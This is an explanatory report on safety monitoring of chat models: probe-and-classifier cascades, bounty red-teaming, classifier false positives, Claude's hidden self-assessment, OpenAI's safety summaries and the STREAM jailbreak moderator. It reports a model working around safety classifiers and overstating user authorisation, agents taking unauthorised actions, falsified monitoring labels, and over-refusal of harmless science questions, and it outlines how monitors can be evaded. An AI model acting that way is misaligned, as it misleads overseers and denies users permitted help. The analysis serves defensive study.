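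w_t = exp(z̄_t / c) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u / c)

L is the loss for one exchange, and ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy between the exchange's label and the smoothed score at token t. Both sums start at the Mth token, where the first full window ends, and the weights w_t add up to 1. The weights are nearly equal when the constant c, called the temperature, is very large, and the loss concentrates on the highest scores as c gets smaller. The researchers used c = 1.

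In a simplified example of this effect, exchanges A and B have four smoothed scores each, two from the shared opening and two from the rest. The probe already scores the rest correctly, with logits of 4 in A and -4 in B. The table shows how the combined loss for the two exchanges depends on the probe's scores for the opening.

| Score for the shared opening | Ordinary loss, averaged over tokens | Weighted loss |
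|---|---|---|
| Harmless (logit -4) | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| Undecided (logit 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The undecided score has a lower ordinary loss than the correct one, but the weighted loss reverses this order. When the probe rates the opening as harmless, each opening token in A has a weight of only about 0.0002, so the mismatch with A's label adds almost nothing to the weighted loss.

Rating all of A as harmless wouldn't avoid a high loss, because four logits of -4 would be weighted equally and give A a loss of 4.0. The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. If one of B's four logits were 4 and the others -4, its weighted loss would be 4.0, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary average. This suits live use, where a single flag blocks everything that follows.

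The weighted loss still doesn't teach the probe exactly where harm begins, because it requires a confident score somewhere in a harmful exchange but doesn't reward an early one. The tests don't reward early flags either. The researchers judged how harmful each complete reply was and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even near the end. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A measure that penalises late flags, like the one Vogt and colleagues used for grooming, would have been informative.

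### How the probe compares with a separate classifier

The team tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tried to get dangerous information. None of the red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The team set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

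About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, or using fewer layers made the probe worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is an important weakness if many users are scientists.

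Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. The researchers used the test set to choose the weights for the average, which usually makes results look too good, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The recorded attacks are a poor test of this because nobody could adapt them after the probe flagged them. The team needed live red-teaming of the complete system to test it.

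### The production cascade

In the production system, which the researchers built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If its score crosses an escalation threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also evaluates the exchange. The system then combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2.0 and the classifier's is -1.0, the combined logit is 1.10 - 0.45 = 0.65, or a probability of about 0.66. The probe's score indicates that the exchange is harmful and the classifier's indicates that it is harmless, but the combined score indicates harm because the probe's score is stronger. The classifier's logit would have to be below about -2.4 to bring the combined probability under 0.5.

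Whether a score of 0.66 leads to a refusal depends on the final threshold, which an operator can set according to how many refusals are acceptable. In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. If a query corresponds to one exchange, fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Many false alarms from the probe are therefore tolerable, because most of them only add a little computation.

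The probe needs a low miss rate because the Haiku classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade at Google, in which two thresholds determine which cases go from a probe to a more expensive language model.

#### Where the savings come from

Before adding the probe, Anthropic's team had built a cascade of two language models. The smaller one checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. The cascade, an updated larger classifier and more efficient software together cut compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used. The updated classifier alone cut compute to a third, so the cascade itself contributed less than a factor of two.

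The smaller model used about 77% of the remaining computation because it had to process everything. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no computation removes that part, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% almost halves the rest. If the original system's computation is set at 100, these changes reduce the cascade's from 27.8 to about 3.5, the figure in the paper. Anthropic puts the additional computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

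### What red-teamers found

The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Language models graded the answers. The most successful attackers could earn $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

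| System | Protected model | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
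| Production cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the ranking by vulnerabilities is uncertain. The production cascade had only one vulnerability, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. That range easily includes the rates of all the other systems. If the cascade were only as robust as the original system, a difference in counts at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

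The evidence of improvement is stronger for the newer designs as a group. Together, they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. A gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed. But these calculations treat queries as independent, and a red-teamer may send thousands of them while refining one attack, so the true uncertainty is greater.

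The systems tested also protected three different models, though the researchers argue, citing their earlier work, that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For both cascades, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, which improved the quality of the attacks. They also raised the rewards for universal attacks and lowered them for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better-informed attackers would make the newer systems look worse, but the new rewards might have discouraged people from submitting partial successes.

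The query count depended partly on the classifier, because the researchers included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They did this to exclude people using the programme for something else, but it could also have excluded attackers who rarely triggered a refusal.

The time needed to find an attack follows a less clear pattern. Four attacks on the original system answered all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also answered all eight, and it took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the cascade of language models took 33 hours on average, and the one found against the production cascade took 30. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail.

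That is encouraging, but an earlier result is a reason for caution. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of language models either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with automated tools and a lot of effort.

These tests all cover one family of harms, where the forbidden content is fairly specific. A probe might also detect grooming or growing distress, but Anthropic would need different rules, training data and tests to find out.

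### How often the system refuses harmless requests

Anthropic ran the production cascade as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, recording the cascade's decisions without letting them affect users. The cascade would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%, a figure taken from the original paper. In the team's four-way comparison, however, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of queries, so the reduction was only about a third. The production cascade also refused more queries than the two systems that came just before it, though it saved a lot of computation and may have been more robust.

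Differences between these rates are hard to interpret. The comparison uses refusals from the first week after each system went live, except that the production figure matches the one from the month-long trial. The traffic and the protected models also changed. The researchers had calibrated the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, yet their rates on real traffic differed by almost a factor of two, so a threshold chosen on public chats gives only a rough idea of the refusal rate on real traffic.

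The 0.05% figure counts all refused queries, although Anthropic presents it as the refusal rate for harmless ones. This barely changes the false-positive rate, because almost all traffic is harmless. But if only one query in 100,000 was a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistakes.

A harmless conversation with 50 queries would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one refusal if false alarms were independent, but they probably cluster among people who work on related subjects.

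This clustering was strong in the original classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers did better at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the scientific knowledge to distinguish difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

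The production cascade's 0.05% refusal rate could hide a similar problem. If all the refusals fell on the 1% of queries about advanced science, the system would refuse one in 20 of those queries.

### Later evidence on false alarms

The production cascade was built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic acknowledges in its help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* that the filters sometimes block legitimate messages. Besides biology, the triggers include encoded data, such as the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code, and long system prompts with complicated conditions. Both can resemble attempts to disguise a request. Anthropic advises users to explain why they are including encoded data, or to continue the conversation with the older Claude Sonnet 4.

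The complaints grew much stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, but most of the evidence from that release concerns different classifiers. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in the model's system card between its standing classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which all its recent frontier models have, and new ones that react to much broader topics, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When a new classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic had prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to release the model sooner.

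Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger this fallback, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, which also mentions an immunologist who set off the filters with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" got a user switched to the weaker model the day after the launch. That error soon disappeared.

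*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned outside test, used 120 harmless exam questions from eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

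One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120 questions. If Opus 4.8 had the standing weapons classifiers, as Anthropic's description implies, the new classifiers probably caused the blocks. The test is too small to show much about the standing classifiers. Although Opus 4.8 refused none of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry and medicine, the standing classifiers' false-positive rate on such questions could still be as high as about 5%.

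Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its announcement *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). It then rewrote the rules, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research but gives no recall figure, so it isn't clear whether the classifier now misses dangerous requests more often.

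Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms by keeping a safety margin, in which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous subjects. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design also still goes to the weaker model. Anthropic considers this work dual-use, so by its definition these blocks are not errors, though a toxicologist might disagree.

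Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* introduced a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), by September the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

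Most of these later figures concern classifiers with a much broader definition of what to block, and none replicates the 0.05% result for the production cascade. They show how much the false-positive rate depends on how broadly a classifier defines what to block, even when the same company builds the classifiers.

Classifiers can also fail because they aren't running. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that software bugs found during development could work as effective jailbreaks, and it recommends testing the system end to end. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much larger gap, in which 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months had no biological classifiers.

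## Claude's self-assessment after each reply

Anthropic's production cascade screens only for help with certain weapons. To look for misuse of any kind, the company also has Claude write a short hidden verdict on the conversation after each reply, a method that Zhang and colleagues call self-assessment. According to Business Today, self-assessment has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026 and is available on every Claude model since Fable 5.

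### What Claude writes

After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

The user doesn't see the hidden instruction or the verdict. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that both also stay out of the rest of the conversation, so Claude doesn't see its earlier verdicts when it writes the next one. Each verdict covers the conversation from the beginning, without a formula like THRD's to carry the risk forward. In the made-up chat about parcel deliveries, Claude might find nothing wrong after the second reply and report likely fraud after the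 fifth.

#### Why it needs so little computation

In a transformer's attention layers, each new token uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. (The keys are the k_j in the attention formula for the Zscaler detector.) While Claude writes, the system keeps these lists in memory, in the KV cache. When the hidden instruction arrives, the cache already holds the keys and values for the whole conversation, so Claude computes them only for the new tokens.

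Suppose a conversation has 20,000 tokens and the safety rules take up another 3,000. A separate classifier starting from scratch would have to process all 23,000 tokens before giving a verdict. Because Claude has already processed the conversation, self-assessment might process only 20 tokens of instruction and write 10 more. Those 30 tokens still have to attend to the 20,000 stored ones, but that is a small part of the work.

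凤凰网 reports that each assessment takes about 10 output tokens and adds less than 2% to computation, measured on real traffic. If a typical reply has 600 tokens, 10 more would add 1.7% to the output, though the share would be much larger for a one-line reply. Ten tokens are too few for a full verdict with a sentence of explanation, so the figure probably applies to the usual case, in which Claude has nothing to report.

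The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, contrasts this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16% for OpenAI's. The comparison is rather generous to self-assessment, because the 24% matches Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers and Anthropic puts the later production cascade at about 1%. Self-assessment's advantage over the cascade is that it covers many more kinds of harm with a similar amount of computation.

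This method saves computation only if the model that had the conversation also assesses it, because another model would have different keys and values and would need to process the text again. Anthropic therefore can't get another model's assessment without the extra computation.

### How Anthropic trained the verdicts

According to 凤凰网, the training had two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments of conversations, and Anthropic then fine-tuned Claude on them.

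The training data contained harmful requests, and Anthropic did not want Claude to learn to produce such text. It therefore calculated the loss only on the assessment. In standard notation, with u_t for the token at position t and A for the positions in the assessment, the loss is

L = -Σ_(t in A) log P(u_t | u_1, ..., u_(t-1))

Claude uses the earlier tokens to predict the assessment, but the loss doesn't reward it for predicting the user's messages or its own replies.

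The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that score well. Anthropic scored each assessment on six points: whether the format was valid, whether Claude correctly flagged a violation, whether it chose the right category and the right subcategory, whether it correctly reported a refusal, and how close its priority was to the teacher's.

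This training seems to be why the instruction can be so short. The teacher had to be given the rules, while Claude has learned to apply them from examples. The drawback is that a change in the rules may require new training, whereas LLaVAShield could adapt to a different list of policies in its input.

Anthropic can make some exceptions without retraining. An administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction that the user is, for example, doing legitimate research on weaknesses in a particular open-source system. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else. Because the note is in the hidden instruction, Claude doesn't have to rely on the user's own claim. Parloa's guard similarly distinguishes what a caller claims from what the system has recorded.

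### What the figures for Fable 5 measure

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with another language model, which can be wrong.

For example, suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful conversations. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them and, by mistake, 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, which gives 78% agreement. Its recall on the harmful conversations could be as low as 58%, if the 220 it left unflagged were all harmful and it also missed the 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Its recall could be as high as 98%, if it rejected all 200 mistakes and caught those 200 missed conversations.

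If the stronger classifier was also Mythos Preview, the 78% partly measures how well Claude learned to imitate its teacher model. Problems that both models miss would not lower the figure.

Zhang and colleagues give these results "at a 1% false-positive rate", but they don't say in their summary which conversations they used to measure it. They probably chose the 1% themselves. 凤凰网 gives the same rate for models of very different ability, which suggests that the team adjusted each model's threshold until it wrongly flagged 1% of some harmless set. If that set consisted of conversations that the stronger classifier hadn't flagged, the 1% is also a measure of disagreement, and correct flags that the stronger classifier missed would count as false positives. It also matters whether the 1% refers to conversations or single verdicts, because false flags on single verdicts add up over a long conversation.

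If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, precision at 78% recall would be only about 7%, even if the 1% false positive rate is per conversation. Reviewers therefore need the priority scores to decide where to start.

#### Larger models and unfamiliar harms

Anthropic also tested models of four sizes. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. Because 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, the two tests probably used different conversations or labels, so the trend across the four sizes is more informative than any one figure.

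The trend fits the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that recognising misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models could be better at it. But agreement with a fixed classifier can only show this until a model's judgment is better than the classifier's, because the model's score falls each time it correctly disagrees.

In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the assessment training and then tested Claude on those harms. Detection hardly fell. 凤凰网 reports recall of between 80% and somewhat over 90% for fraud, and Prothom Alo gives 90% for the two harms. This is useful to operators, who can't collect examples of every scheme in advance. But a language model's general training includes a great deal of text about fraud, so the experiment shows that Claude can apply the assessment format to a harm already covered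 there. A harm that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

### From flags to an investigation

A self-assessment flag does not block anything. Anthropic relies on its exchange classifiers, probes and other real-time safeguards to stop harmful replies. In a test of self-assessment as a live blocker, more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Anthropic's dedicated blocking classifiers have given much stronger protection in separate tests.

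凤凰网 attributes the weak result to feedback, since a block, like Roblox's hash signs, shows an attacker which wording to change, while an offline flag doesn't.

Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team. Grouping helps because a small account rarely gets several false flags on the same day. Suppose one harmless conversation in 10,000 gets a high-priority flag, errors are independent, and three flags in a day trigger a review. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would reach three by chance about once in 6,500 days. A customer with 100,000 would average ten false flags a day and reach three almost every day. A fixed threshold would therefore work badly for large customers unless Anthropic corrected for volume, as Roblox does.

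In one reported case from August 2026, self-assessment found more than 100,000 violations related to child sexual abuse in the traffic of a single customer using Claude through its API. Anthropic sent evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

One such flag could come from a survivor describing past abuse or a lawyer preparing a case. Random errors could not plausibly explain 100,000 flags, since at a rate of 1% they would require ten million harmless conversations. But a systematic error could, for example if a charity used Claude to sort abuse reports and set off the same false flag all day, so a person still has to find out what the customer is doing. The number of offenders is also unclear, because the customer may be a company that passes on requests from many users.

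In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate scams in which the fraudster wins the victim's trust and then proposes a fake investment. It also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train a rival model. In other cases, it recorded that Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised, which a classifier looking only for harmful requests could easily miss.

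Some misuse is spread over several sessions, so a verdict on a whole conversation covers only part of it. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for such patterns across requests. The customer's own security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Anthropic receives information about the flags but can't read the conversations, which stay in storage the customer controls.

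### When Claude has been misled

O'Shei (2026), a software developer, objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment relies on the same model that wrote the reply. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to cooperate, Claude must recognise the harm while the attacker's text is still in its context. A small moderation model may understand less of the conversation, but the attacker has not already persuaded it.

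Whether Claude's self-assessment catches a harmful reply depends on how the attacker got it. A role-play prompt may get Claude to answer without convincing it that the request is harmless, so Claude could still give the right verdict when asked directly about safety afterwards. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes leading models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", meaning roughly that they may answer a request even though they would classify it as harmful. This is a defect in their refusals, but it means self-assessment could still catch harmful requests they failed to refuse.

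False claims are harder to deal with. Suppose a user says that a company has hired them to test its network. If Claude believes this, it will probably help and then find nothing to report. A separate classifier might believe the claim too, because it sees the same transcript and can't check with the company either. A newer model won't necessarily do better. In an audit by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A second model would help less here than information from outside the conversation, such as the administrator's note.

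Zhang and colleagues describe Claude's self-assessment as an additional layer of defence and report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can fail to detect harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to evade the safeguards.

The cases that other methods missed are good evidence that self-assessment makes different mistakes from Anthropic's other classifiers, but they don't show how often a jailbroken Claude judges its own conversation harmless. Estimating that would require the recall on harmful conversations in which Claude complied. When Claude has refused, it has usually recognised the harm already, so it should find the conversation easy to flag. If Claude had refused in half of the conversations behind the 78% figure and flagged all of those, it would have flagged only 56% of the rest.

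O'Shei expects operators to keep both self-assessment, to catch subtle patterns over several turns, and fixed controls that a model's reasoning cannot override.

Self-assessment could also fail if Claude had a reason to hide something. A model that deceives the user in its reply could also lie in its verdict, as 凤凰网 points out. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presented case studies of models from several developers, including one on falsified AI-monitoring labels. The researchers were looking for bad behaviour in simulations, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

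In real use, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and a few even rarer problems affected fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If Claude made the same false claim about permission in its self-assessment, the verdict would wrongly clear the conversation.

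## OpenAI's safety summaries for distress and violence

Claude's self-assessment happens after each reply and doesn't change the conversation. OpenAI has worked on using the conversation history differently, to make ChatGPT's next reply more careful after earlier signs of distress or violent intent.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described the weakness the company wanted to fix. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its rules forbid. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity. OpenAI could adjust the classifiers' thresholds, but that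 would not make the model's own answers more reliable.

### The allegations in the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published this statement on the day that Matt and Maria Raine sued the company over the April 2025 suicide of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. Fortune (2025) and Tech Policy Press also reported 377 flagged messages, but apparently took the figure from the lawsuit, so they don't confirm it independently.

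If the figures are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so many of the flags were weak. The weekly rise is more informative than most individual scores, although some of it may reflect heavier use, since according to the complaint he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. The last photograph he uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, despite months of related messages.

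The Raines also allege that OpenAI's technology could have analysed whole conversations for signs of crisis, but they don't identify a system that was doing so at the time. They say the per-message scorer flagged many warning signs, but no rule triggered a response as the flags accumulated. OpenAI's August 2025 statement described human review for users who were planning to harm others, but no equivalent for self-harm.

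OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. That statement neither confirms nor disputes the message counts. Both sides' numbers could be right, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give harmful answers in between.

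The complaint also cites the documentation OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in multi-turn tests. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on isolated prompts. The drop fits OpenAI's own account of long conversations, but the requests in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain all of it.

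Elliot Taylor is more cautious about ending conversations than the lawsuit, which treats doing so as an obvious safeguard. His company, ThroughLine, connects chatbot users in crisis with helplines on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that if someone discloses a crisis and the AI shuts down the conversation, nobody else knows about it and the person may still be without support. Cutting off a person in distress could do harm even when the classifier is right, while blocking a harmless conversation mistaken for a jailbreak usually just annoys the user.

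### What a safety summary does

In May 2026, OpenAI announced two changes to how ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It had trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs from earlier in the same conversation, and it had introduced safety summaries, which carry such information from one conversation to another.

A safety summary is a short factual note about something a user said earlier. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes one when the earlier context may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. Mental health experts helped the company decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. OpenAI hasn't published the rules. It says only that it keeps summaries for "a limited time", that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and that they are not personalisation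 or long-term memory.

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he hates a former colleague and wants to hurt her. Two days later, he opens a new chat and asks how to find out when an office building empties. Even a perfect conversation-level classifier would have no reason to flag the second chat, because nothing in it is alarming. If ChatGPT had a note such as "On Monday, the user said he wanted to hurt a former colleague", it could decline to help with the timing, try to calm the situation and suggest someone to talk to.

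In the notation used for conversation-level classifiers, the classifier's score p_t depends only on the turns x_1, ..., x_t of the current conversation. With a safety summary, a model first condenses k earlier conversations, c_1, ..., c_k, into a note m, and ChatGPT then writes its reply y using both the note and the current turns:

m = h(c_1, ..., c_k)

y ~ P(y | m, x_1, ..., x_t)

The output of h is a text note, and ChatGPT itself determines how to use it. A running risk score could indicate that a user's recent chats were worrying, but the note can also include the reason, so that ChatGPT refuses to discuss the office building and still helps with a tax return.

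The drawback is that the reply now depends on two models. If the first one overlooks the threat, the second chat looks ordinary again. If it mistakes a passage from a crime novel for the user's own intention, ChatGPT may treat the novelist as a possible threat in several later chats. The summary may also omit the sentence that would have corrected the mistake. OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or correct a summary.

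### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, performance "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

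OpenAI gives no baselines and does not say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The gains do limit how high the earlier rates could have been, because no rate can exceed 100%. If g is the gain written as a decimal, the earlier rate was at most 1/(1+g) for a relative gain or 1-g for a gain in percentage points.

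| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier rate, if relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

On either reading, ChatGPT had previously failed at least a third of the self-harm tests in long conversations. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this isn't ChatGPT's failure rate in ordinary use. Without a baseline, the small gain for harm to others could mean that ChatGPT was already doing well or that the new training helped less with violence.

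The safety summaries are meant to connect separate chats, so the results for single conversations are better evidence about the training than about the summaries. The results across conversations are relevant to the summaries, but OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use the summaries more carefully, and it published no test that separates the two effects.

In more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, the average score was 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI does not say whether people or a model did the scoring. The lower accuracy score matters because a relevant but wrong summary is the kind most likely to make a reply worse. An average of 4.34 could mean that about a third of the summaries scored 5 and the rest scored 4, with only trivial errors. If the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that five in six were perfect and one in six was completely wrong.

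OpenAI also checked whether adding summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but it is weak evidence about the few people most likely to be flagged by mistake, such as crisis-line volunteers or people who write about murder.

Even rare mistakes could affect a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If one in 100,000 of them got a mistaken summary each week, that would be about 9,000 people.

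### STREAM, a moderator that writes warnings

OpenAI has not released the model that writes its summaries, but *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, STREAM, in enough detail to examine. STREAM puts a small language model between the user and the chat model. The small model reads the conversation so far and, if it finds a risk, adds a written warning to the user's latest message. The chat model then determines whether and how to answer. STREAM is designed to defend against jailbreaks rather than recognise distress, and it works only within one conversation.

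#### How the team trained it

The training data consists of 2,177 conversations in which automated attackers tried to get harmful answers from GPT-4 models. Human raters judged whether each turn showed an intention to attack. They assigned each turn that did to one or more of 37 categories, such as fraud, drugs or self-harm, and rated its severity from 0 to 10.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then received each conversation with the human labels and wrote reasoning that led to those labels. Kuo and colleagues used the results to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The loss covered only the text the moderator had to produce, as in the training of Claude's self-assessment.

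The moderator reasons for up to 400 tokens. It then outputs an alert of 0 or 1 and, if the alert is 1, a short warning. Software extracts the warning and discards the reasoning.

The raters knew each attacker's goal from the start, which helped them label the innocent-looking first steps of an attack. But a student might ask the same opening questions for an essay, and a moderator trained on these labels could learn to warn about both. Kuo and colleagues don't mention any ordinary conversations in the training set that could have served as hard negatives. They also prompt the moderator to flag any plausible harm, "however remote", and to choose 1 when in doubt.

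#### Fewer successful attacks, and some wrong answers

The team tested STREAM against the automated attackers Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack. ActorAttack hides a harmful goal behind questions about a person connected with it, and some of the training conversations also came from it. An attack counted as successful only if a judging model gave the reply the worst score for harm. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the chat model. The last column shows that model's accuracy on a sample of 1,140 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test.

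| Moderator | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Correct MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 64% | 36% | 98% | 91.1% |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | 80% | 60% | 94% | 91.1% |
| The DeepSeek model before fine-tuning | 82% | 58% | 98% | 90.4% |
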